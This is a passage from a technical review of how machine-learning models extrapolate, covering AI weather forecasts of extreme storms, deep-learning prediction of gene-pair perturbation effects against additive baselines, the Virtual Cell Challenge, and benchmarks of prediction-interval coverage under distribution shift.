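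The result is good evidence that GraphCast applies to Dubai what it learns about rain elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the cap left the strong storms' winds and moisture in the data with false rainfall totals, which taught the network that such conditions produce at most 30 mm. A model trained without those storms might behave differently. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would mean deleting the storms and training from scratch, as with FourCastNet, which they thought would take too much computation for GraphCast.

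The similar storms in the Dubai result come from a belt that reaches well into the middle latitudes, which suggests that matching dynamics matter more than matching location.

### Why forecasts of heavy rain fall short

GraphCast underestimated extreme rain even for storms inside its training distribution. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm.

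A weather model may underpredict the peaks of strong storms because such storms are rare and have little influence on the training loss. It may also do so because training on squared error favours the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes given the input. If 60 mm of rain is certain to fall on one of three neighbouring towns, each equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 20 mm for every town. The position of a storm becomes uncertain over several days, so a model trained this way smooths the peaks even when the training data contain plenty of strong storms.

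FuXi's results suggest that smoothing lowers the peaks in its longer-range forecasts. It forecast a Dubai peak of about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm, above the local record, one day ahead. The event was equally rare in both cases, so a low peak in a five-day forecast is poor evidence that a network can't go beyond its training range. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

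Two University of Chicago accounts of this research sound contradictory, but both can be right because an event can be unprecedented in one region or in the whole record. *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* (May 2025) reported that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (October 2026), from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, attributes forecasts of unprecedented events to learning from other regions. Hassanzadeh explained in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the models can forecast an event that has no precedent in one region if it happens occasionally in another.

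### One architecture and one type of storm

The hurricane experiment disproves the assumption that a network with excellent average scores must have learned enough about the atmosphere to forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on, but it doesn't show that every network would fail. Sun and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other AI weather models because they learn in the same basic way, but they call this speculation. They chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available and needed little enough computing to train 25 times.

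FourCastNet's design may be poorly suited to this purpose. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) ran AI models on altered versions of a 2017 storm in California and compared them with a physics-based model. In the test furthest from present conditions, AFNO, the architecture behind FourCastNet, lost almost the entire signal after 24 hours.

Other architectures also have trouble with storm intensity. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models mostly beat physics-based ones on tropical cyclone tracks but are weak on intensity. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the track but underestimated the storm's strength, which the physics-based model did not. The training data of such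 models include strong storms, so these errors may come from smoothing and the rarity of strong storms. They don't show whether a different network would pass the noTC test.

Other types of extreme weather could behave differently. Sun and colleagues think models may be able to learn some of them from weaker examples. The evidence on record-breaking heat, cold and wind is disputed, and *Beyond the record* (2026) challenges the view that AI generally fails on these extremes.

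### Manufacturing the missing storms

If the model fails because it has seen no strong hurricanes, one remedy is to generate examples for it to train on. Giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help if the data contains none. Sun and colleagues favour generating the examples with physics-based models, and two groups have since built methods that could supply new examples.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, turn forecasts of ordinary hurricanes into forecasts of extreme ones. They aim for a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They use NeuralGCM, a model that solves equations of motion and adds a learned correction. Because the whole program is differentiable, they can calculate how each change in the starting state would alter the forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, they adjust the starting state to lower the pressure at Sandy's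 landfall point, with a penalty for large adjustments. Hurricane Fiona of 2022 reached 976 hPa near Nova Scotia in the unaltered forecast and 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast in the altered one, compared with Sandy's minimum of 940 hPa. The same procedure worked on four other hurricanes.

The method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona from randomly altered starting states, and none came close to the manufactured storm. Their grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, and most of the strengthening came from changes to a mid-latitude weather system that merged with Fiona. In the noTC case, training on mid-latitude storms did not prepare FourCastNet for tropical ones, so training on hybrid storms like this one may not help much either.

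In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues steer 400 parallel runs of a simple climate model, PlaSim, towards a heat wave while tracking each run's probability. At set times, a fast AI model forecasts where each run is heading, and the algorithm copies the promising runs and stops others. In the simplest version, a run that represents 1 in 400 summers is replaced by four copies that each represent 1 in 1,600, so the final frequencies stay correct.

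With those 400 runs, the method matched the frequencies from 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, even for the rarest heat waves over France and the US Midwest. Four hundred ordinary runs gave accurate frequencies only up to about the 50-year heat wave. For a 10,000-year event, the method reduced computation by a factor of more than 100 on most measures, though the gain in precision for France peaked at a factor of about 25. The AI model alone, with 50,000 runs, got the frequency of even ten-year heat waves wrong. But it was good enough to rank the runs, and PlaSim simulated the extremes.

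Lancelin and colleagues propose training AI models on such catalogues. A network trained on them would also learn PlaSim's errors, and the study does not address how closely PlaSim's rarest heat waves resemble real ones.

Generative models are another possible source of extreme storms. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown such models producing physically realistic extremes beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a test much like theirs, in which 96 extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, were withheld from a generative rainfall model called StormGen. The researchers then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall, and many fell in the excluded range of duration and intensity. However, they instructed StormGen to produce a storm of the extreme type,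 as defined from the training data. A forecasting model would have to predict from the state of the atmosphere that an extreme storm is coming.

Hakim and Agrawal leave training on synthetic storms to future work, and Lancelin and colleagues only propose it. A direct test would be to add synthetic tropical cyclones to the noTC set, retrain FourCastNet and repeat the forecasts of the 20 Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues expect it to be difficult to place a synthetic storm in otherwise realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

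## Predicting the effect of gene pairs never altered together

FourCastNet's training data contained no strong tropical storms. In genetics, a training set can contain every part of a new input but not their combination, as with the building that had a large floor area and a small volume.

A gene's expression, the amount of RNA a cell makes from it, indicates how active the gene is. Biologists can increase a chosen gene's expression with a technique called CRISPR activation, then measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. They can also do this with two genes at once, but they can't try every pair. A hundred genes form 4,950 pairs, and the roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million. If a model could predict the response to untried pairs, biologists would know which ones are worth testing.

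### What single-gene experiments can supply

Take one measured gene and write y₀ for the logarithm of its expression in untreated cells. Switching up gene A changes this value by a, and switching up gene B changes it by b. With both switched up, the value is

y = y₀ + a + b + i

The last term, i, is the interaction, the part of the joint response that the two single effects don't account for. Measurements of untreated cells, of A alone and of B alone determine y₀, a and b, but every value of i fits these measurements equally well. The additive prediction sets i to zero.

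Suppose, with base-2 logarithms, that the measured gene stands at 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A switched up and 7 with B switched up. The additive prediction for the pair is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. The experiment on the pair could still give any of these results:

| Value with both genes up | Interaction | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0 | None |
| 7.2 | −0.8 | Buffering: the joint effect is smaller than the sum |
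| 8.9 | +0.9 | Synergistic: the joint effect is larger than the sum |
| 4.5 | −3.5 | Opposite: expression falls, though each gene alone raises it |

The size of an interaction depends on whether expression is measured on a logarithmic or a raw scale. One unit of a base-2 logarithm is a doubling, so here A doubles the expression, B quadruples it, and the additive prediction is an eightfold rise, from 32 to 256. Adding the raw increases predicts 32 + 32 + 96 = 160. Adding logarithms means multiplying the effects, which is the rule that gave the larger yield for the field with fertiliser and irrigation.

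### Seven deep-learning models against a sum

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) uses a dataset that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. The dataset records the expression of 19,264 genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line, after biologists raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained each model on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then tested it on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

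Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models. Two of them, GEARS and CPA, were built to predict how cells respond to gene alterations. The other five are foundation models, large networks pretrained on measurements of many single cells. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation had reported that their models could predict the effects of altering genes. The other three foundation models, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were not designed for this task, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a linear regression that converts each network's internal representation into expression values.

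They compared the models with two simple baselines that use no data on pairs. One always predicts the expression of untreated cells ("no change"), and the other is the additive prediction.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, measured as the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes, and for a correlation that measures how well a model predicts the pattern of changes, regardless of their size.

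One reason may be that interactions are rare, which leaves little room to improve on the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 1,000 genes in each of the 124 pairs and found interactions in 5,035 of the 124,000 values, or about 4%, using a threshold set so that about 5% of detections would be false. If a pair had 40 interactions of size 0.5 among 1,000 genes, they would add 40 × 0.25 = 10 to the squared error of the additive baseline. A model that captured all 40 interactions but was off by 0.1 on every gene would have the same squared error, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

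A biologist might accept a larger average error from a model that finds the interactions. To test whether the models find them, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues flagged an interaction wherever a model's prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold. At each of several thresholds, they measured the share of real interactions found and the share of flags that were false. This test excludes the additive baseline, which never predicts an interaction. None of the seven models did better than the no-change baseline.

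The no-change baseline contains no information about interactions, but some of the interactions it predicts are real. In the invented example it predicts 5, which is 3 below the additive prediction, so it counts as predicting an interaction for that gene. It does so wherever the two single effects add up to a large total, and it is right whenever the joint effect is buffered. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of measured values and synergy for 0.6%, and no value moved in the opposite direction to both single effects. The deep-learning models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

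For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same value whichever genes had been activated, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real values. This looks like the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, although the benchmark did not identify the cause.

The comparison has some limits. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues capped fine-tuning at three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. The pair test also uses a single dataset from one cancer cell line. They did ask the developers of all the models to review the code. CPA's developers submitted a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the original version.

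### When the sum must be right

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, worked out conditions under which an additive model can be trusted on unseen combinations. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. For a given class of models, they define

τ = the largest possible value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²]

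over all functions f and g in the class. If g is the true relation and f the fitted model, the squared error in use is at most τ times the squared error in training.

When the class is very flexible, τ is infinite for combinations outside the training support. Dong and Ma prove that even two-layer neural networks can agree perfectly on P and differ greatly on Q. They therefore consider only sums f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where each part can have any shape but depends on a single feature. For features with separate values, such as "normal" and "switched up", they prove that

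τ ≤ (2/λ₂) · (largest ratio of Q to P for any single feature value)

λ₂ measures how well connected a network is, where the network has a point for each value of each feature and a line between any two values that occur together in training. It is zero if the network is in separate pieces. So the bound is finite if every individual value met in use also occurs in training and the training combinations link all the values.

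Suppose a third of the training cells are untreated, a third have gene A up and a third have gene B up, and the model must predict cells with both up. All the values are linked, because A up and B up each occur with the other gene normal. Here λ₂ is 0.5, and each "up" value is three times as common in the cells being predicted as in training, so τ is at most (2/0.5) × 3 = 12. The exact value is 9, because errors of 0.1 in each of the three known cases can add up to 0.3 for the pair, and 0.3² is nine times 0.1².

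Now suppose the training data contain only untreated cells and cells with both genes up. Every value still occurs in training, but the network splits into two pieces. If the joint effect is 3, the single effects could be 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 10 and −7, and these all fit the data equally well.

Dong and Ma prove a similar result for continuous features when each pair is jointly normal. If each feature has the same distribution in the training and test data, τ is at most the number of features divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, this bound is 2/0.05 = 40.

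The factors that combine need not be recorded in the data. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An additive decoder rebuilds the image as a sum of partial images, each computed from its own block of those numbers. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an additive decoder that reproduces the training images exactly also produces correct images for unseen combinations of the factors.

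They tested this on pictures of two balls that move up and down, with no training picture showing both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder and an ordinary decoder both reproduced the training pictures with small errors, but only the additive decoder could generate pictures with both balls high. On pictures with both balls in the upper half, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7 on a measure of how well the learned numbers matched the balls' true heights.

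The proof requires that the true images are sums of parts, that each part is nonlinear enough to be told apart from the others, and that the training combinations form one connected region. It also requires factors that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover genes that are either normal or turned up. Dong and Ma's result for discrete values is closer to the gene experiments. Additivity can also fail in images, as when one ball passes behind the other, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from their harder dataset.

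### How an interaction breaks the guarantee

The simplest interaction is a product. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if genes A and B are switched up and 0 otherwise, and let the response of a measured gene be

y = c · x₁ · x₂

The response of a gene that needs two activators at once is roughly a product. It is c with both A and B, and 0 in untreated cells, with A alone or with B alone. If the training data don't include the pair, an additive model fits them exactly by predicting 0 everywhere. Its error on the pair is then c, which could be any size. Dong and Ma's guarantee doesn't apply because the true relation is not a sum. They also prove a version for approximately additive relations, with an extra term proportional to the squared error of the best additive model. For this product that term grows with c², so the bound grows too.

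A change of scale can remove some interactions. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results extend to products if taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as it does for the field's yields. Taking logarithms doesn't work here because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

Another approach is to assume a multiplicative form. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) gives conditions under which bilinear models, which multiply a representation of one feature by a representation of the other, can predict unseen combinations. In the simplest case, each entry in the table is a row factor times a column factor, so the missing yield is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. For the two activators, the same formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which leaves the missing value undetermined.

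*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* uses the noise in the outcomes as extra information. Suppose the response to two drugs is g(x₁ + x₂ + noise), where g is a curve and the x's are doses. One drug at dose 1 with noise of +1 gives g an input of 2, the same as both drugs at dose 1 with no noise. The spread of the single-drug outcomes therefore shows how g behaves at inputs that single doses would not reach without noise. This works only if the noise enters inside g. The proof also excludes polynomial curves, so it doesn't cover the product above, because x₁·x₂ is a difference of two squares.

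The method had mixed results on two screens of cancer drugs, where the models trained on single drugs and predicted combinations. In a screen of 38 compounds, its mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for an additive neural network. In a larger screen of 101 drugs, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. A method that models interactions may not predict better than an additive one, even with more than a million single-drug measurements.

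### Weak baselines and disputed metrics

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some earlier comparisons may have been too easy. The linear model that scGPT's developers used as a baseline appears to predict no change for any gene absent from training. For single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with a no-change baseline, a linear model based on a gene regulatory network, and CPA, which was not designed for unseen genes.

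Other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that their own simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that averages of the training profiles did about as well. For a gene pair, one of its baselines averages the two single-gene profiles instead of adding their effects. In the invented example, this baseline predicts 6.5, which is closer than the additive prediction of 8 if the true value is the buffered 7.2.

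Researchers still dispute whether these comparisons use the right metrics. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, points to newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and leaves the question open. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) describes a rebuttal on the grounds that the metrics are miscalibrated. The objection has some force when most genes barely respond, because a prediction near the average then has a low error even if it captures little biology. However, the additive baseline also won on the correlation metric, which doesn't reward predictions for being small.

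### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran into the same problem in a public competition. Its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge used 300 genes whose activity researchers had reduced one at a time in human embryonic stem cells. According to BiopharmaTrend, entrants received the results for 150 genes to train on, with 50 more for a live leaderboard and 100 for the final test. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

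Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. Because the scoring did not penalise doing worse than the baseline, the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. One was a discrimination score, which measures whether a gene's predicted effect is closer to its true effect than to the effects of other genes.

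Exaggerating a prediction can raise this score. Suppose turning down gene A changes two measured genes by +3 and −3, while turning down gene B changes them by +1 and 0. If the prediction for A is +0.5 and −0.5, the sum of its absolute differences is 5 from A's true effect but only 1 from B's. Multiplying the prediction by 20 puts it 14 from A's effect and 19 from B's, so it is now closer to the right gene's effect, although its error has almost tripled. gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that simple transformations of this kind multiplied some scores, and that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

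The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a deep network with statistics such as how often each gene responded in the training data. The team told Arc that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression model first published in 1970 led the leaderboard for a time and finished 15th. A generative model from Altos Labs won a prize that Arc added for the best average rank on seven metrics.

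Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task, scored on six metrics. Entrants had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had only gene expression from untreated cells, though they could train on any other data. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November. Illumina (2026) credits the win to its own Billion Cell Atlas, and DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments.

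This fits another result from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who also tested predictions for single genes that were absent from training. The only method that consistently beat the others was a linear model that learned its description of each altered gene from a separate dataset of single-gene experiments. In two of the three tests, that dataset came from a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly.

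Neither challenge tested predictions for gene pairs, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find interactions. Measuring more pairs would provide direct evidence about interactions. The 124 pairs in the Norman data are 2.5% of the possible pairs among its 100 genes.

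## Whether uncertainty estimates hold on seven engineering datasets

Measuring gene pairs is slow, so a biologist would want to know which predictions are least reliable. Many regression methods return a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does, and a 95% interval is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Calibration can fail outside the training range. In the earlier test on glazed buildings, the intervals of tree-based models contained only 2 to 4% of the true loads. That test was part of a benchmark from October 2026, in which Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Eleven of the methods always return an interval, while the twelfth can return none.

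### Intervals from a spread of predictions

A Gaussian process treats the outcome at each input as normally distributed, so its 95% interval is the predicted mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The variance is the noise plus the uncertainty about the function, which grows with distance from the training inputs until it reaches the variance the modeller assumed before seeing any data. For the three invented buildings in the glazing example, with a prior standard deviation of 3 kWh/m² and no noise, the interval is 19.9 ± 5.5 at 40% glazing. At 90% it reaches its maximum width, 19 ± 5.9, or about 13 to 25. If the load kept rising at the same rate as in the data, it would be 35 at 90% glazing, far outside the interval.

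An ordinary neural network needs an added method to produce an interval. One approach, developed around 1990, is the Bayesian neural network, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Drawing the weights many times gives many networks, and so many predictions for the same input. Finding the exact distribution of the weights takes too much computation for most networks, so practitioners approximate it.

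Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty that takes little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. They proved that leaving it on at prediction time, and running the same input through the network many times, approximates a kind of Gaussian process. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, calculates the predictive variance as the variance across those runs plus a term for noise. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them far beyond the range of the data. A standard network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still nonsensical, but the estimated uncertainty was large.

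A simpler method is to train several networks from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance s², and training minimises the average of

½ · log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

over the training outcomes y. A larger s² reduces the penalty for errors but increases the logarithm, and the sum is smallest when s² equals the average squared error. Each network thus learns how far outcomes typically lie from its own mean, at inputs like those in training.

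To combine M networks, write μ* for the average of their means. The variance of the combined prediction is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ sₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The average of the ensemble members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1. The average prediction is 12 and the variance of the means is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so the total variance is 1 + 2 = 3 and the 95% interval is 12 ± 3.4. If all five members predict 12, the variance of the means is zero and the interval is 12 ± 1.96, even if the true value is 30.

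Networks with the same design and training data can easily give the same wrong answer. Experiments in *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, show that when all members of an ensemble have a similar systematic error, the ensemble's estimate of noise in the data includes that error, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low. For example, if every member is off by 2 at inputs with no noise, minimizing the loss gives each one a predicted noise variance of s² = 4. Deep ensembles are still the de facto standard for neural networks, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), although their advantage narrows if the individual networks are properly calibrated.

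### Intervals from quantiles and held-out errors

Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 95% interval, one model predicts the value that 2.5% of outcomes fall below, and another predicts the value that 2.5% of outcomes exceed. Only the loss has to change. For the upper end, the loss grows by 0.975 for each unit the prediction is too low and by 0.025 for each unit it is too high. Raising the prediction therefore reduces the loss as long as more than 2.5% of outcomes lie above it. The interval reflects noise in the outcomes, but not uncertainty about the function.

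Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, can put an interval around any model's predictions. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) analyses the split version, in which the model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest. With 99 held-out examples, the researcher sorts the absolute errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 2.3, as the half-width of every future interval. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

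This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors and gets wide intervals, but the coverage is the same. With n held-out examples, the required rank is 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, so no finite interval has the 95% guarantee when n is less than 19.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a method that always covers 95% of the inputs and never covers the other 5% satisfies it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the result that the guarantee cannot be extended to each input separately without assumptions about the data.

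Conformal intervals can vary in width. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts with a quantile regression band and measures how far each held-out outcome falls outside it. If the required correction is 0.5, a band from 20 to 24 becomes 19.5 to 24.5. Another conformal method divides each held-out error by the Gaussian process's standard deviation at that input, so the intervals are wider where that standard deviation is larger.

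The rank argument fails when new examples come from a different distribution. According to the review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the underlying model determines the shape of conformal intervals, and the intervals do not control extrapolation outside the held-out data.

### Seven datasets and three degrees of shift

Random test sets cannot reveal this failure, so Lawal and colleagues split each dataset by a variable that an engineer might push beyond its range in the training data.

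| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (speed relative to hull length) up to 0.35 | Froude number above 0.35 |
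| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Speeds up to 21 knots | Speeds of 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of a jet engine | Engines with compressor faults | A set that also includes fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide in a city street | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The table shows the hard shift. In the first five datasets, the training and test data don't overlap on the chosen variable, so every prediction is extrapolation. The turbofan and air-quality tests are conditional shifts, with training and test inputs that overlap widely.

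For comparison, Lawal and colleagues also tested every model with no shift, on a random 30% of the data from the training side. Between these two extremes is a soft shift, in which each row has a chance of entering the training set that falls as the chosen variable rises. The chance is 50% for a row at the average, 82% for a row one standard deviation below it and 18% for a row one standard deviation above. Training and test data then cover the same range, but the test data contain more high values. (The turbofan data have no such variable, so the soft-shift training set there includes a random fifth of the engines from the new set.)

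Lawal and colleagues tuned every method only on data from the training side, since an engineer has no other data before deployment, and repeated each test with five random seeds. The benchmark is small, with at most 3,000 rows in each training set and one cut-off on one variable per dataset. Only the air-quality data come from equipment operating in the field over time, and three of the other datasets come from simulators.

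### Coverage and point errors

The next table gives averages over the seven datasets, in per cent. The worst subgroup is the band of inputs with the lowest coverage, such as the oldest concrete. Widths and point errors are percentages of the range of outcomes in the whole dataset.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width, hard shift | Point error, hard shift |
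|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 | 56 | 21 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96 | 90 | 81 | 54 | 29 | 30 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 | 41 | 36 |
| Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88 | 81 | 72 | 40 | 15 | 19 |
| Random forest, quantiles | 93 | 92 | 87 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81 | 81 | 72 | 48 | 25 | 19 |
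| Neural network, quantiles | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 | 27 | 39 |
| Conformal, boosted trees, constant width | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 | 22 | 18 |
| Conformal, boosted trees, quantiles | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 31 | 19 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 | 67 | 21 |

Without distribution shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test points on every dataset, as their guarantee implies. The Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles have no such guarantee, but they still covered at least 92% on every dataset.

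Even without shift, the conformal result depends on which data the researcher holds out. The turbofan data contain many rows from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues held out random rows, the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines, so the held-out errors were too small. The constant-width method's intervals were then about a quarter narrower than when whole engines were held out, and they covered 90% of the test points for new engines instead of 96%. In the worst band of remaining life, they covered 78% instead of 90%.

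Under soft shift, average coverage fell only a little, but most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average. On the concrete, yacht and naval data, the subgroups are bands of the variable that shifts, so the worst one shows how coverage falls with distance from most of the training data. The conformal Gaussian process lost only four points, because its intervals widen where data are sparse.

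Under hard shift, the average coverage of each of the 11 methods fell to between 40% and 75%. Across methods, coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets, where single results ranged from 0 to 100%, and 81% on the two conditional shifts. A statistical test showed no consistent ranking of the methods on a score that combines interval width and coverage, though with only seven datasets it could have missed real differences.

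The point errors were 4–6% of the range without shift and 18–39% under hard shift. The typical increase was 1.4-fold for the power plant, 5.6-fold for the buildings and 70-fold for the yachts. Coverage tended to fall more where the point errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74). A few measurements from the new conditions would therefore give an early warning, because large errors there are a sign that the intervals have also failed.

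Methods with small point errors can still have poor coverage. Tree-based models had the smallest point errors, followed by Gaussian processes, and neural networks other than Monte Carlo dropout had the largest. The three methods with the smallest errors covered only 40 to 55% of the outcomes because their intervals were narrow.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), an earlier benchmark on images, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön found much the same pattern. They trained networks to count the cells in synthetic microscope images with 50 to 150 cells, then tested them on images with 1 to 200. A deep ensemble's 90% intervals covered about 59% of the counts. If the test counts were spread evenly and coverage inside the training range stayed at 90%, coverage outside it was only about 27%. With no shift, the five common methods they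 tested all covered close to 90%. On six datasets of real images with shifts, none of the five, including conformal prediction, reached 90%.

### Why the intervals miss

Every tree-based method, conformal or not, covered 0% of the yacht test data. As with the glazed buildings, the prediction and the interval both stay constant beyond the last split, while hull resistance rises steeply when the Froude number exceeds 0.35.

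Gaussian processes had the highest coverage under hard shift and also the widest intervals. On the naval data, a Gaussian process with the common radial basis function kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes. With the kernels that tuning selected, the intervals shrank to 1.4 times the range and coverage fell to 80%.

Deep ensembles fail in a more useful way because their interval widths still help rank the errors. Under hard shift, their intervals covered only 60% of the outcomes, but the median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65 across the datasets. If the errors on three predictions are 2, 4 and 8 and the half-widths are 1, 2 and 4, all three intervals miss, but the ranking is perfect and doubling every width would fix them. Even without rescaling, an engineer could use the widths to decide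 which predictions to check first. For the tree-based quantile methods, the correlation was only about 0.22, so rescaling would help much less.

The right scale factor is hard to find in advance because the training data would give a factor suited to inputs like those in training. Lawal and colleagues did not test rescaling and list this omission among the benchmark's limits.

Other recent tests show that an ensemble's ranking of its predictions by uncertainty can be reliable in one application and wrong in another. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a five-member ensemble that predicts how quickly a plasma in a fusion device loses its vertical position. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases where the members agreed most and 18.3 per second in the quarter where they agreed least. For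 simulated plasmas beyond the training range in SPARC, a different device, the standard deviation across members clustered above 50 per second, twice the threshold for the least certain quarter.

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), by contrast, ensembles that predict the energy of groups of atoms became more certain, or no less certain, as the atoms moved further from the arrangements in the training data. A modern graph neural network had the same problem. An ensemble would behave like this if all its members drifted towards the same value far from the data, as the image networks of Kang and colleagues did. So the spread in the fusion model is good evidence about that model, but it doesn't justify trusting the spread of an untested ensemble.

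### An air-quality sensor's first winter

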